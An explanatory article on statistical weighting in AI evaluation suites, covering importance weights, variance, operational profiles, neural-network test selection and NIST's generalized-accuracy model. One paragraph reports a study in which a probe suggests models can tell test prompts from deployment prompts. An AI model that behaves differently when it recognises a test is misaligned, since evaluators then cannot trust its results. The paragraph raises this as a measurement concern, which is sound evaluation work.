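# Weighting test cases in AI evaluation suites, and what the weights show about untested inputs

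## What a weighted test score estimates

An AI evaluation suite is a fixed collection of test cases that developers, researchers or regulators use to measure how well an AI system performs or how often it fails. Each test case, or item, consists of an input (a question, task or prompt) and a rule for scoring the response. Evaluators combine the item scores into a single figure, usually a percentage, and use it to draw conclusions about untested inputs. Pollsters similarly question a thousand people to describe a country, and most of the statistics needed here come from survey sampling.

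A weight is the share of the final score given to an item or group of items. The target population is the full set of inputs, with their frequencies, that someone wants to make a claim about, such as everything customers will type into a bank's chatbot next month. A stratum (plural strata) is a group of inputs that the evaluator treats as alike for sampling or weighting.

An unweighted average also has weights. They are equal, but someone has to choose whether they are equal across items or across groups of items, such as subjects. When subjects differ in size, weighting items equally gives larger subjects more influence on the score, and weighting subjects equally reduces the influence of each item in a larger subject. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) scored one set of answers to MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 14,042 items in 57 subjects, in three ways. Llama-3-70B-Instruct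 got 79.69% when every subject counted equally, 79.55% when every item did, and 77.62% when Hait doubled the weight of 23 scientific and quantitative subjects. All 15 models ranked in the same order under all three weightings, but the three weightings Hait chose were similar.

Weights matter much more when performance differs sharply between strata. In a hypothetical suite of 200 items, half are routine requests and half are hard ones.

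| | Routine | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the suite | 100 | 100 |
| Failures | 2 | 30 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 30% |
| Share of the suite | 50% | 50% |
| Share of actual use | 95% | 5% |
| Cost of one failure | 1 | 10 |

The raw failure rate is 32 out of 200, or 16%, which is a good estimate for someone whose requests are half routine and half hard. If 95% of actual requests are routine, the same answers give an estimate of 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%, nearly five times lower.

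### Frequency, severity and difficulty

Evaluators use the word "weight" for three quite different things.

A frequency weight is the probability that an input from the target population is of a given kind. Software engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system receives in use its operational profile. The 95% and 5% in the example are frequency weights, so the 3.4% calculated from them is a rate of failure in use.

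A test score can average over the wrong unit. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), an economic model of AI systems whose reliability varies from task to task, gives the example of a bridge made of alternating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans are the dangerous ones. The average span is 5 metres long. But a person walking across spends 80% of the way on long spans, so the average length of the span they are on is 6.8 metres. Both averages are correct, but the first gives each span equal weight and the second gives each metre equal weight. Similarly, a benchmark that counts every topic once understates users' exposure to weakly covered topics if they spend most of their time on a few of them.

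A severity weight represents how much one failure matters compared with another. With the costs in the table, the expected cost per use is 0.95 × 0.02 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.30 × 10 = 0.169. The unit is the cost of one routine failure, so the closeness to the raw failure rate of 16% is a coincidence. If a hard failure cost 500 instead of 10, the expected cost would be about 7.5, whereas a failure rate can't exceed 1. Hard requests produce 44% of the failures in use and 89% of the cost. The calculation also depends on how often each type of request occurs. Applying the costs to the raw suite gives 1.51 per item, which would be the expected cost per use if half of all requests were hard.

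The severity of an error depends more on the use and the user than on the test item. Gans models this by reducing the benefit of relying on the AI by the expected squared error divided by a stakes parameter. The parameter is small when errors are serious or hard to check, which makes the reduction larger. The same answer, with the same chance of being wrong, can therefore be useful to one person and useless to another.

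An item's difficulty depends on which solvers are used to measure it. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a study of how writing style affects scores, sorted prompts into ten difficulty strata by the average performance of all the models it tested. With different models, some prompts would have been in different strata. Item response theory also needs a set of solvers, because it estimates difficulty and ability together from patterns of success and failure.

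Giving hard items extra points can be reasonable, for example to separate strong systems from very strong ones, but the result is then no longer the failure rate for any particular user. Counting each hard item double in the example gives 62 out of 300, or 20.7%, which is the failure rate for a user who sends two hard requests for every routine one. Such a user may exist, but the items' difficulty is no evidence of that. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* used difficulty more carefully, to define groups, and weighted each group by its frequency in the original benchmark. Some prompts had been lost in rewriting, unevenly across difficulty levels, and the weights restored the original mix.

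So only frequency weights, by themselves, turn a score into a rate of failure in use. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) draws a similar line for leaderboards of AI agents. It separates success on the observed task mix, success reweighted to a stated population, and utility under a rule that trades success against resources, and it warns against reading an order under one of these as an order under another. The orders can differ, so which system is better depends on which figure the buyer wants. Suppose a rival system fails 6 routine items and 5 hard ones. Its raw failure rate is 5.5%, far better than the first system's 16%. In use it fails 5.95% of the time, which is worse than the first system's 3.4%. Its expected cost per use is 0.082, about half the first system's 0.169.

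### The weighted estimator

A suite might devote half its cases to hard inputs that make up only 5% of use because failures are informative, and a random sample of 200 requests would contain only about ten hard ones. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) presents a family of methods for testing neural networks. Some of them deliberately sample more heavily from inputs on which the network has low confidence, then correct for this when estimating accuracy.

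The standard correction is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Let N be the number of inputs in the target population, let y be 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let π be the probability that a given input enters the test. Then, summing over the tested items:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ (y / π)

*Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (Dagdoug and Haziza, 2026) interprets 1/π as the number of population units that one sampled unit represents. If the bank's chatbot receives 100,000 requests a month, 95,000 of them routine, then each of the 100 routine items represents 950 requests and each hard item represents 50. The two routine failures therefore represent 1,900 failed requests, and the thirty hard ones represent 1,500. The estimated failure rate is 3,400 in 100,000, or 3.4%.

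Often there is no list of inputs to draw from, only a distribution. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the matching formula for that case. Write p(x) for the probability of input x in the target population, q(x) for its probability of being sampled for the test, and n for the number of items:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ w·y, where w = p(x)/q(x)

The ratio w, called the importance weight, is 0.95/0.50 = 1.9 for routine items and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1 for hard ones. The weighted estimate is (2 × 1.9 + 30 × 0.1)/200, which is again 3.4%. The estimator works because each input is drawn with probability q and weighted by p/q, so q cancels and leaves p. The cancellation fails for any input where q is zero but p is not.

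Sometimes an evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant, for example that routine requests are nineteen times as common as hard ones. The self-normalised form handles this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

estimated failure rate = Σ w·y / Σ w

With weights of 19 and 1, this gives 68/2,000, which is again 3.4%. The drawback is a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) uses this form to compute deployment-weighted scores for language models.

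For independent samples from each stratum, Hait gives the textbook variance of an estimate like the 3.4%. Each stratum contributes its squared share of use times the variance of a single item, divided by the number of items sampled from it, and the contributions are added. For a yes-or-no outcome, the variance of one item is the failure rate times the success rate. The routine stratum contributes 0.95² × 0.02 × 0.98/100, about 0.000177, and the hard stratum contributes 0.05² × 0.30 × 0.70/100, about 0.000005. The square root of the total gives a standard error of about 1.35 percentage points. About 97% of the variance comes from the routine items, even though they produced only two failures. For the expected cost, the standard error is about 0.026, and three quarters of the variance comes from the hard items.

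Two standard errors either side of 3.4% gives a range of roughly 0.7% to 6.1%. I would not rely on the lower end, since the estimated contribution of hard requests alone is 1.5 points. The normal approximation is crude here because the stratum with 95% of the weight has only two failures. With zero failures it breaks down, and testers need other bounds.

A different split of the 200 items would have given a more precise estimate. The classical rule, which Hait restates, allots items in proportion to each stratum's share of use times its standard deviation. Here that means about 171 routine and 29 hard items, for a standard error of 1.10 points. To apply the rule, the tester would have to guess the failure rates in advance. The tester could also expect to see only about 12 failures instead of 32, so getting more failures to study means accepting a less precise estimate.

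### Effective sample size

Unequal weights usually waste some of the sample. Kish's effective sample size, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, expresses the loss as a number of items:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a hundred items weighted 1.9 and a hundred weighted 0.1, it is 40,000/362, or about 110. On this measure, the 200 items give an estimate about as precise as 110 equally weighted ones would.

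The figure of 110 is a rule of thumb. A random sample of 110 requests would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, but the suite's is 1.35, about what a random sample of 180 would give. Owen derives the formula by assuming that every item has the same variance and that the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. In the example, the heavily weighted items rarely fail, so their outcomes vary little. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the usual derivation relies on so many assumptions that it is hard to regard the formula as even a reasonable approximation.

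A very small effective sample size is still a good sign that a weighted estimate is unreliable, but a moderate one shows very little about the estimate's accuracy. Owen describes a simulation of a software project, meant to estimate the chance of a very long overrun. In it, 10,000 draws had an effective sample size of 4.9 because a single draw held 43% of the weight. After better tuning, 200,000 draws had an effective sample size of only 7,470, yet the variance was about 1,200 times lower than plain sampling would have given.

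### Six assumptions

Getting from the tested items to a rate in use takes six assumptions.

1. Coverage: every kind of input in the target population had some chance of being tested.
2. Known probabilities: the evaluator knows, or can estimate, how likely each kind of input was to enter the test and how common it is in use.
3. Likeness within strata: untested inputs in a stratum fail as often as the tested ones.
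4. Unchanged behaviour: the system responds to an input in use as it would in the test.
5. Independence: within a stratum, one item's failure does not make another's more or less likely.
6. Correct grading: the scoring rule marks all the real failures as failures, and nothing else.

Coverage failures are harder to notice than the others. Dagdoug and Haziza give the example of a web survey, which cannot reach households without internet access, however the statistician weights the rest. Suppose 1% of the chatbot's use is of a kind that the suite never sampled, and the other 99% splits as before. The chatbot might never fail or always fail on the untested kind, so its overall failure rate can lie anywhere from 0.99 × 3.4% (about 3.4%) to one percentage point higher (about 4.4%), before any sampling error. The width of the range equals the untested share. A one-point range is tolerable for a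 claimed failure rate of a few per cent, but far too wide to support a claim of one failure in ten thousand.

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), which reweights one benchmark's prompts to predict scores on another, treats extreme weights as a sign that the two sets of prompts barely overlap. This check can detect thin coverage but not missing coverage, because an input that was never in the test has no weight. The 200 weights in the example remain 1.9 and 0.1 whether or not the extra 1% exists.

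The second assumption covers both halves of the ratio p/q. If hard requests are 10% of use instead of 5%, the failure rate is 4.8%. That shift is as large as the standard error, which doesn't account for it. On the sampling side, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) demonstrates the problem with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users graded the responses themselves. When the analysis ignored how the sample was collected, the bias persisted as the sample grew and the intervals narrowed, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Hand-picked hard cases have the same defect. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that an audit of such cases can reveal failures but can't estimate a rate without a justified sampling model and weights.

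Random sampling within each stratum satisfies the third assumption, apart from chance error. But many suites use items that people wrote rather than sampled. If the people who wrote the hard items made them as difficult as they could, 30% overstates how often hard requests fail, and reweighting the strata won't correct it. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* makes assumptions three and four explicit in its model, which lets the mix of input profiles change between test and use but keeps the distribution of outcomes within each profile fixed.

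There is some reason to worry about the fourth. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to judge whether prompts looked like tests or real deployment. The probe classified only 14.8% of the original benchmark prompts as deployment-like. Targeted rewriting raised the share to 26.4%, while random rewriting raised it only to 15.1%. These percentages depend on the classifier's threshold, and a difference in activations need not change the response. But if test prompts are recognisable as tests, evaluators need separate evidence that the model behaves the same way in deployment.

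Whether the test items are independent affects the precision of the estimate more than the estimate itself. If the 100 routine items were 50 questions in two wordings each, and both wordings always passed or failed together, the estimate would still be 3.4%, but the standard error would rise from 1.35 to about 1.9 points. Evaluators also have to choose what to treat as random. Dagdoug and Haziza hold the outcomes fixed and treat only the selection of units as random, whereas *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) also describes an approach that treats the data themselves as draws from a larger superpopulation.

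Weights magnify grading errors too. Wrongly marking one correct answer as a failure adds 0.95 points to the estimated rate if the item is routine, but 0.05 if it is hard. A grader's record on the suite also may not hold in actual use. Suppose it catches 95% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good responses. By the formula in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, 78% of flagged responses are real failures when the true failure rate is 16%, but only 40% are when it is 3.4%. The grader is the same in both cases, but at the lower rate there are many more good responses to flag by mistake for each real failure.

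Adding items does little for most of this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that larger item pools and tighter intervals help only with generalising to more items of the same kind, not to deployment conditions or to a broad ability such as reasoning. Ten times as many items would cut the standard error in the example to about 0.43 points but would not narrow the one-point gap from the untested 1% of use.

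### An average rate and a single input

A claim is calibrated when its stated rate matches the rate people later observe, or when its stated intervals contain the observed values as often as they should. If the 3.4% is exactly right, forecasting a 3.4% chance of failure for every request will be calibrated across all requests, with about 34 failures per thousand. An operator needs this figure to staff a complaints desk. But it is not the failure rate for either kind of request, since routine ones fail 2% of the time and hard ones 30%.

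Strata can be split further with no natural stopping point. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the usual way to estimate an individual probability. Alice's chance of dying within a year, for example, is taken to be the death rate of a large enough group that includes her. But Alice belongs to many groups with different death rates, and philosophers call the question of which one to use the reference class problem. The same problem applies to requests. Suppose half of the hard items are in Portuguese and account for 27 of the 30 failures. A hard request in Portuguese then belongs to three classes, each with an accurate failure rate: 3.4% for all requests, 30% for hard requests and 54% for hard requests in Portuguese.

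*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that no argument for the step from group to individual is offered by people who read a calibrated risk score as the probability for the individual who received it. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) lists overall calibration and calibration within subsets as separate properties. The blanket forecast of 3.4% is calibrated overall but not on hard requests alone.

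Unlike with Alice, a tester can run the same prompt through software a hundred times and count the failures. If the system's answers vary from run to run, this measures the failure rate for that prompt under those settings. If the system always gives the same answer, the rate is either 0% or 100%, and the 2% rate for routine requests describes only the mixture of prompts. Either way, the measurement covers only the prompt the tester ran, and the customer's next request is probably a different one.

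The customer benefits from a way to tell the kinds of request apart beforehand. In Gans's bridge, a walker who can see the supports crosses the short spans and stays off the long ones. An operator who could recognise hard requests and pass them to human staff would face a 2% failure rate on the rest, without any improvement to the system.

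## Operational profiles in software and neural network testing

An ordinary program usually gives the same output for the same input and state, so the randomness in its failures comes mostly from which inputs its users send. A fault affects some set of inputs, and the program fails when someone sends one of them. Two companies can run identical copies and see different failure rates because their staff use different features.

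Software engineers separate two kinds of testing. Debug testing aims to find as many failures as possible so that programmers can fix the faults behind them. Operational testing estimates how often the program will fail in use, so testers draw inputs in proportion to their frequency in use. Guerriero and colleagues note that operational testing was central to Cleanroom, a development method from IBM in the 1980s, and to software reliability engineering.

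### Musa's five steps

*Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993), by John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories, gives the best-known method for finding those proportions. Musa started with the organisations that use a system and narrowed down to the operations the software carries out. The table applies his steps to a bank chatbot, with invented figures. Each percentage is a share of the line above it.

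| Step | What it establishes | Example | Share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer profile | Which organisations use the system | Retail banks, 80% | 80% |
| 2. User profile | Who uses it within them | Phone-app customers, 50% | 40% |
| 3. System-mode profile | Under what operating conditions | Overnight, with no human staff, 25% | 10% |
| 4. Functional profile | What task the user wants done | Card payments, 20% | 2% |
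| 5. Operational profile | What the software does, on what inputs | Opening a dispute, 50% | 1% |

A run of 3,000 tests should therefore include about 30 overnight card disputes. The figures can come from logs of an earlier version or, for a new product, from people who know the customers. An error at any level carries through to the final test counts. If half of the app requests arrive overnight instead of the estimated quarter, the disputes should get 60 tests.

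Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, write the probability of failure per input as an integral over the profile:

λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if x causes a failure and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the profile's probability density at x. For a finite list of inputs, the integral is the sum of the probabilities of the failing ones. Each failing input adds its share of use to λ, so one that makes up 1% of use adds one percentage point, and a million that nobody sends add nothing. If the tests are random draws from the profile, the share that fails estimates λ without further weighting.

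### A run without failures

Well-made software often passes all its tests, and the estimate of λ is then zero, with an estimated standard error of zero. What the tester needs is an upper limit. A program that fails with probability λ on each independent test will pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − λ)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the λ at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − λ)ⁿ = 0.05, so λ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

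The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small λ the logarithm of 1 − λ is close to −λ. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 0.1%. A program with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than one time in twenty. A single failure in the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For a system that runs continuously, the limit on the failure rate after t hours without a failure is 3/t, so demonstrating that the system meets the requirement takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel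 would still need 340 years. If a failure occurs and programmers fix the fault, they have a new program and the count starts again.

Redundancy is meant to achieve very low failure rates without testing for them directly, but it relies on the versions of a program failing independently. Separate teams might write three versions, with the system taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails on one input in 10,000, a testable rate, and the failures are independent, at least two versions fail together on about three inputs in 100 million. But if all three teams misread the same part of the specification, and all three versions fail together on one input in 100,000, the system fails over 300 times as often as calculated. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody could confirm independence at the required level without the amount of testing that redundancy was meant to avoid.

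Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). For an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failing. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours therefore require observing a billion failure-free hours first. An observer who starts out far more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the starting assumption. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, and judged it too weak to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

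Neither argument rules out modest claims. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if a computer can run and grade them.

Measuring coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, doesn't solve the problem for the extreme claims. Walkinshaw, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory*, derive a number of random tests after which further tests are unlikely to reach new code, and they check it on 7,198 units of Java code and a simulated driving system. But a line of code can run correctly on one input and fail on the next, so their bound does not give a failure rate. They also cite several studies that found only a weak link between coverage and the ability to expose faults.

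### When the profile changes

The 3/n limit applies only to the profile that the tests came from. Suppose the chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, 30 of them overnight card disputes. Then thieves steal a batch of card numbers, and these disputes grow from 1% to 20% of requests. The software is the same and so are the test results. For disputes, though, the evidence is only 30 passes, and the limit for that class is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5%. For everything else it is still about 0.1%. With the new shares, the overall limit is

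0.20 × 9.5% + 0.80 × 0.1% ≈ 2%

which is twenty times the original figure. (Adding two separate 95% limits is slightly too cautious here. A joint calculation gives 1.9%, the case in which disputes fail 9.5% of the time and nothing else ever fails.)

Reweighting the old results hides the problem. The weighted failure rate is still zero, because there are no failures to weight. Kish's effective sample size falls from 3,000 to about 646, and using that number in the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.46%, roughly a quarter of the correct one. The result is too low because the rule assumes equal weights, whereas each dispute test now counts for about 25 times as much as a test of any other kind.

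The remedy is cheap if the operator notices the change. Another 570 disputes without a failure would bring the overall limit back to 0.1%.

### Estimating the profile of a neural network's inputs

Musa's method needs categories that people can list. An image classifier receives grids of pixels, and no customer survey will reveal how likely each grid is. Zhao and colleagues estimate the profile from data instead. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and compute

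λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate inside that cell. They get the first factor from kernel density estimation, which puts a smooth bump on each recorded input and adds up the bumps. For the second, they feed the classifier random inputs from the cell and compare its answers with the cell's correct label.

The experiments used three artificial datasets of points in a square and two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes).

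| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Failure rate, cells weighted equally | Failure rate, cells weighted by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Points, sparse data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Points, dense data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

The profile changes the estimate substantially in some rows. In the main example it raises the estimate by nearly two thirds, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also common.

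The comparison with ordinary test error is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the profile. If so, the ordinary test error already estimates λ, and the second and last columns should agree apart from chance. On the sparse data they differ by a factor of almost ten. Zhao and colleagues attribute such gaps to how robust the classifiers are to small changes in the input. Another likely cause is their handling of empty cells, where no recorded input supplies a correct label, so they choose one by a vote among the classifier's own answers. If the classifier is wrong on 90% of a cell, the vote adopts the wrong label and the method records a failure rate of 10%. This would make the gap widest where data are sparse and narrowest where they are dense, as in the table. They concede that the voting assumption is strong if the network has regions where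 it performs very badly.

The estimates are higher than the test error on the image collections. For these collections, the method tests many slightly altered images and treats all small alterations as equally likely. Real variation, such as a change in lighting, may look quite different from these alterations, and users may rarely send the altered images that fool the network.

The assumption of independent errors between cells also fails. The shares have to add up to 1, so overestimating some means underestimating others. In the main example, each bump is about 50 times as wide as a cell, so one recorded input shifts the estimates for thousands of cells together. This may be why the reported 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899% is implausibly close to the estimate of 0.4891%. The published figures also seem to contain an error, since the stated variance of 0.000004 would put the limit at about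 0.88% under the paper's own formula.

Scale is another obstacle, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For CIFAR10, Zhao and colleagues compressed the images to 16 dimensions and tested only the 23,000 most-used cells. At 6.74 seconds per cell, that is about 43 hours of computing. They suggest covering, say, 99% of the profile and assuming the system fails on the rest, but this adds one percentage point to the estimated failure rate.

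Their simplest and most useful suggestion is to estimate the profile from unlabelled logs of real use. Labels aren't needed because estimating how common an input is doesn't require knowing the right answer to it. An operator can keep updating the estimate while the system runs and watch for sudden shifts, such as the chatbot's wave of disputes.

### Looking for failures and correcting the estimate

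Other researchers collected a large pool of unlabelled inputs from use and treated it as the population, instead of estimating a density. They then asked which few hundred inputs to label, because labels can be very expensive. To check a network that reads medical scans, for example, a hospital may need a biopsy for each image. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) surveyed the field in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and knew of only two papers that explicitly considered the operational profile in testing neural networks.

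The earlier of the two was by Li, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. They first tried stratifying inputs by the network's confidence in its answers. The most confident 80% of inputs got 20% of the labels, and the two less confident tenths got 40% each. When the training data matched the test data, the variance of the accuracy estimate was 20% to 38% of that from random sampling. They then swapped the labels of two digits in the training data, which made the network confidently wrong about both, and the variance rose to roughly three to four times that of random sampling. The scheme gives each labelled input in the confident stratum 16 times the weight of one in the other strata, so it works badly when confident answers are often wrong.

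Li and colleagues' main proposal, cross-entropy sampling, builds a small sample that resembles the whole pool, as judged by the outputs of the network's last hidden layer, rather than looking for failures. The algorithm starts with 30 random inputs. At each step it considers 300 random groups of five and adds the group that brings the sample's distribution closest to the pool's. Li and colleagues then take a plain average over the sample, with no correction. In 20 experiments the variance was between 38% and 71% of random sampling's, so they needed about half as many labels for the same precision. They call the average unbiased, but their argument depends on the sample matching the pool, and the algorithm only approximates a match.

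DeepEST takes the opposite approach. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, argue that a representative sample of an accurate network's inputs wastes most of the labels on correct answers. After a random first pick, DeepEST makes 80% of its picks with a preference for inputs that look likely to fail, for example because the network's confidence is low, and the rest at random. It then corrects the estimate with a version of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which in its basic form is

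estimated failure rate = (1/nN) × Σ (z / π)

where N is the size of the pool, n is the number of draws, z is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability of picking that input on a single draw. It is the same inverse-probability idea as the importance weights of the previous section, applied draw by draw. With 200 draws, a failure that had the same chance as any other input adds half a percentage point to the estimate. One that was ten times as likely to come up adds 0.05 points, and one that was a tenth as likely adds 5 points.

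On a digit classifier that was 99% accurate, 200 random tests found about two failures on average, while DeepEST guided by confidence found about 45 of the 95 in the pool. The loss of precision varied between networks. On one CIFAR10 network, the same version found 85 failures against 13 for random sampling, but the mean squared error of its accuracy estimate was about seven times as large as random sampling's. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found fewer failures but gave the most precise estimates on three of the five networks.

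In the 2024 DeepSample study, the same researchers compared eight techniques on nine image classifiers and two steering models. On most of the classifiers, all the techniques except DeepEST and a two-stage method estimated accuracy about equally well. The two-stage method's estimates jumped whenever it found a failure on an input that had seemed low-risk, because such failures carry very large weights. In three cases its error was larger with 800 tests than with 50. Guerriero and colleagues recommended two compromises that also pick inputs in proportion to their apparent risk: simple unequal probability sampling, which can pick an input more than once, and RHC sampling, which picks each input at most once. With 200 tests guided by confidence on MNIST, these two methods found 69.8 and 70.6 failures respectively, against 14.6 for random sampling.

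### The 2026 replication on language models for code

All of those networks processed images. Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (June 2026) repeated the comparison in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify code. The tasks were to detect clones (two pieces of code that do the same thing), security vulnerabilities, and technical debt (shortcuts that will make code harder to maintain). They combined 12 selection strategies with seven measures of risk, added random sampling, and ran each resulting method 30 times on each model, for 43,350 runs at each test budget. The strategies did not include cross-entropy sampling.

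The table gives results for 200 tests, with confidence as the measure of risk. The first figure in each cell is the typical error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points, and the second is the number of failures found.

| Strategy | Clones | Technical debt | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2.5 / 41 | 3.4 / 80 | 3.4 / 77 |
| K-centre stratification | 1.9 / 42 | 2.8 / 80 | 3.1 / 76 |
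| Simple unequal probability | 2.6 / 44 | 3.2 / 89 | 3.7 / 83 |
| DeepEST | 5.6 / 76 | 8.2 / 102 | 8.5 / 95 |
| RHC sampling | 9.1 / 83 | 11.7 / 102 | 12.5 / 92 |

K-centre stratification spreads its strata across the whole range of risk scores and samples at random within each one. It and a closely related method gave the best accuracy estimates overall, but the gain was modest. If error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, 200 stratified labels gave estimates as accurate as about 240 to 350 random ones would, depending on the task. Stratification found no more failures than random sampling.

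DeepEST found more failures, as in the earlier studies, but its accuracy estimates were about as good as those from labeling 30 to 40 random inputs. This may be partly because DeepEST is designed for rare failures, while most of these models got a quarter to a half of their answers wrong, or more. Because at least a fifth of its picks are random, no failure can count for more than about five times its normal weight. Weights up to that limit are harmless when failures are rare, but for a model that fails on 30% of inputs, they allow a standard error of up to about 8 points with 200 tests, compared with 3.2 for random sampling. The replication is therefore weak evidence of how DeepEST would perform on a system that seldom fails.

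The figures for RHC sampling are suspicious. In survey theory, RHC sampling is at least as precise as picking inputs with replacement using the same probabilities, and in the 2024 study the two methods found almost the same number of failures. In the replication, RHC sampling found nearly twice as many failures as the other method on the clone task and had more than three times the error. The two studies may have run different procedures under the same name. Asgari and colleagues list implementation errors as a threat to their results.

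The choice of estimator also made a large difference. On the clone task, two strategies used the same sampling design and the same measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The typical error was 34.9 points with the Horvitz–Thompson formula and 6.3 points with the self-normalised form. An evaluator who can draw only one sample would do better with the self-normalised form, despite its small bias.

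All the tasks involved choosing labels, so the results don't cover models that write code. Asgari and colleagues used each benchmark's test set as the pool of operational inputs and counted an estimate as correct if it matched the model's accuracy on that set. This tests the sampling methods fairly, but it can't show whether the pool resembles what programmers would submit.

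## NIST's model of questions asked and questions not asked

Evaluators usually run a system on every question in a benchmark, so they know its score on those questions quite well. They have no data on similar questions that the benchmark could have included but didn't. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, gives separate names to the score on the benchmark's own questions and the score on the wider set of similar questions, and shows that the two need different margins of error. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the paper in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

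Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. The statistical model treats the benchmark's questions as random draws from this larger set, called a superpopulation, which is usually hypothetical.

A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so write pⱼ for the probability that it answers question j correctly. For a benchmark of n questions,

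benchmark accuracy = (1/n) × Σ pⱼ

generalized accuracy = the mean of p over the whole superpopulation

The average score on the benchmark estimates both. The difference lies in how far off it is likely to be.

### Why generalized accuracy needs a wider interval

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions. A model answers 140 of them correctly on 95% of runs and the other 60 correctly on 45% of runs, so its benchmark accuracy is 80%. The variance of one answer to a randomly chosen question is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, and it splits into two parts:

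between questions: B = 0.7 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.3 × (0.45 − 0.80)² = 0.0525

within questions: W = 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.1075

B is there because some questions are harder than others, and W because the model is inconsistent on the same question. If the evaluator asks each of the n questions K times, the variance of the average score is

for benchmark accuracy: W/(nK)

for generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nK)

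More runs shrink only the terms that contain K. They don't change B/n, which comes from the choice of questions. A different draw of 200 questions might have contained 50 or 70 hard ones instead of 60.

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.32 points | 2.83 points |
| 10 | 0.73 points | 1.78 points |
| 100 | 0.23 points | 1.64 points |
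| No limit | 0 | 1.62 points |

In this example, adding new questions reduces the standard error of generalized accuracy much more than repeating the same ones. Ten runs of 200 questions produce 2,000 answers and a standard error of 1.78 points, while a single run of 800 different questions would produce 800 answers and a standard error of 1.41 points.

The common shortcut is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, which gives the 2.83 in the top row. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, describes how the shortcut performed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. More runs per question narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and a statistical model narrowed them further. All the methods gave similar accuracy figures.

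The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An evaluator who runs every question ten times and reports the 0.73 as the standard error for questions in general understates that error by more than half.

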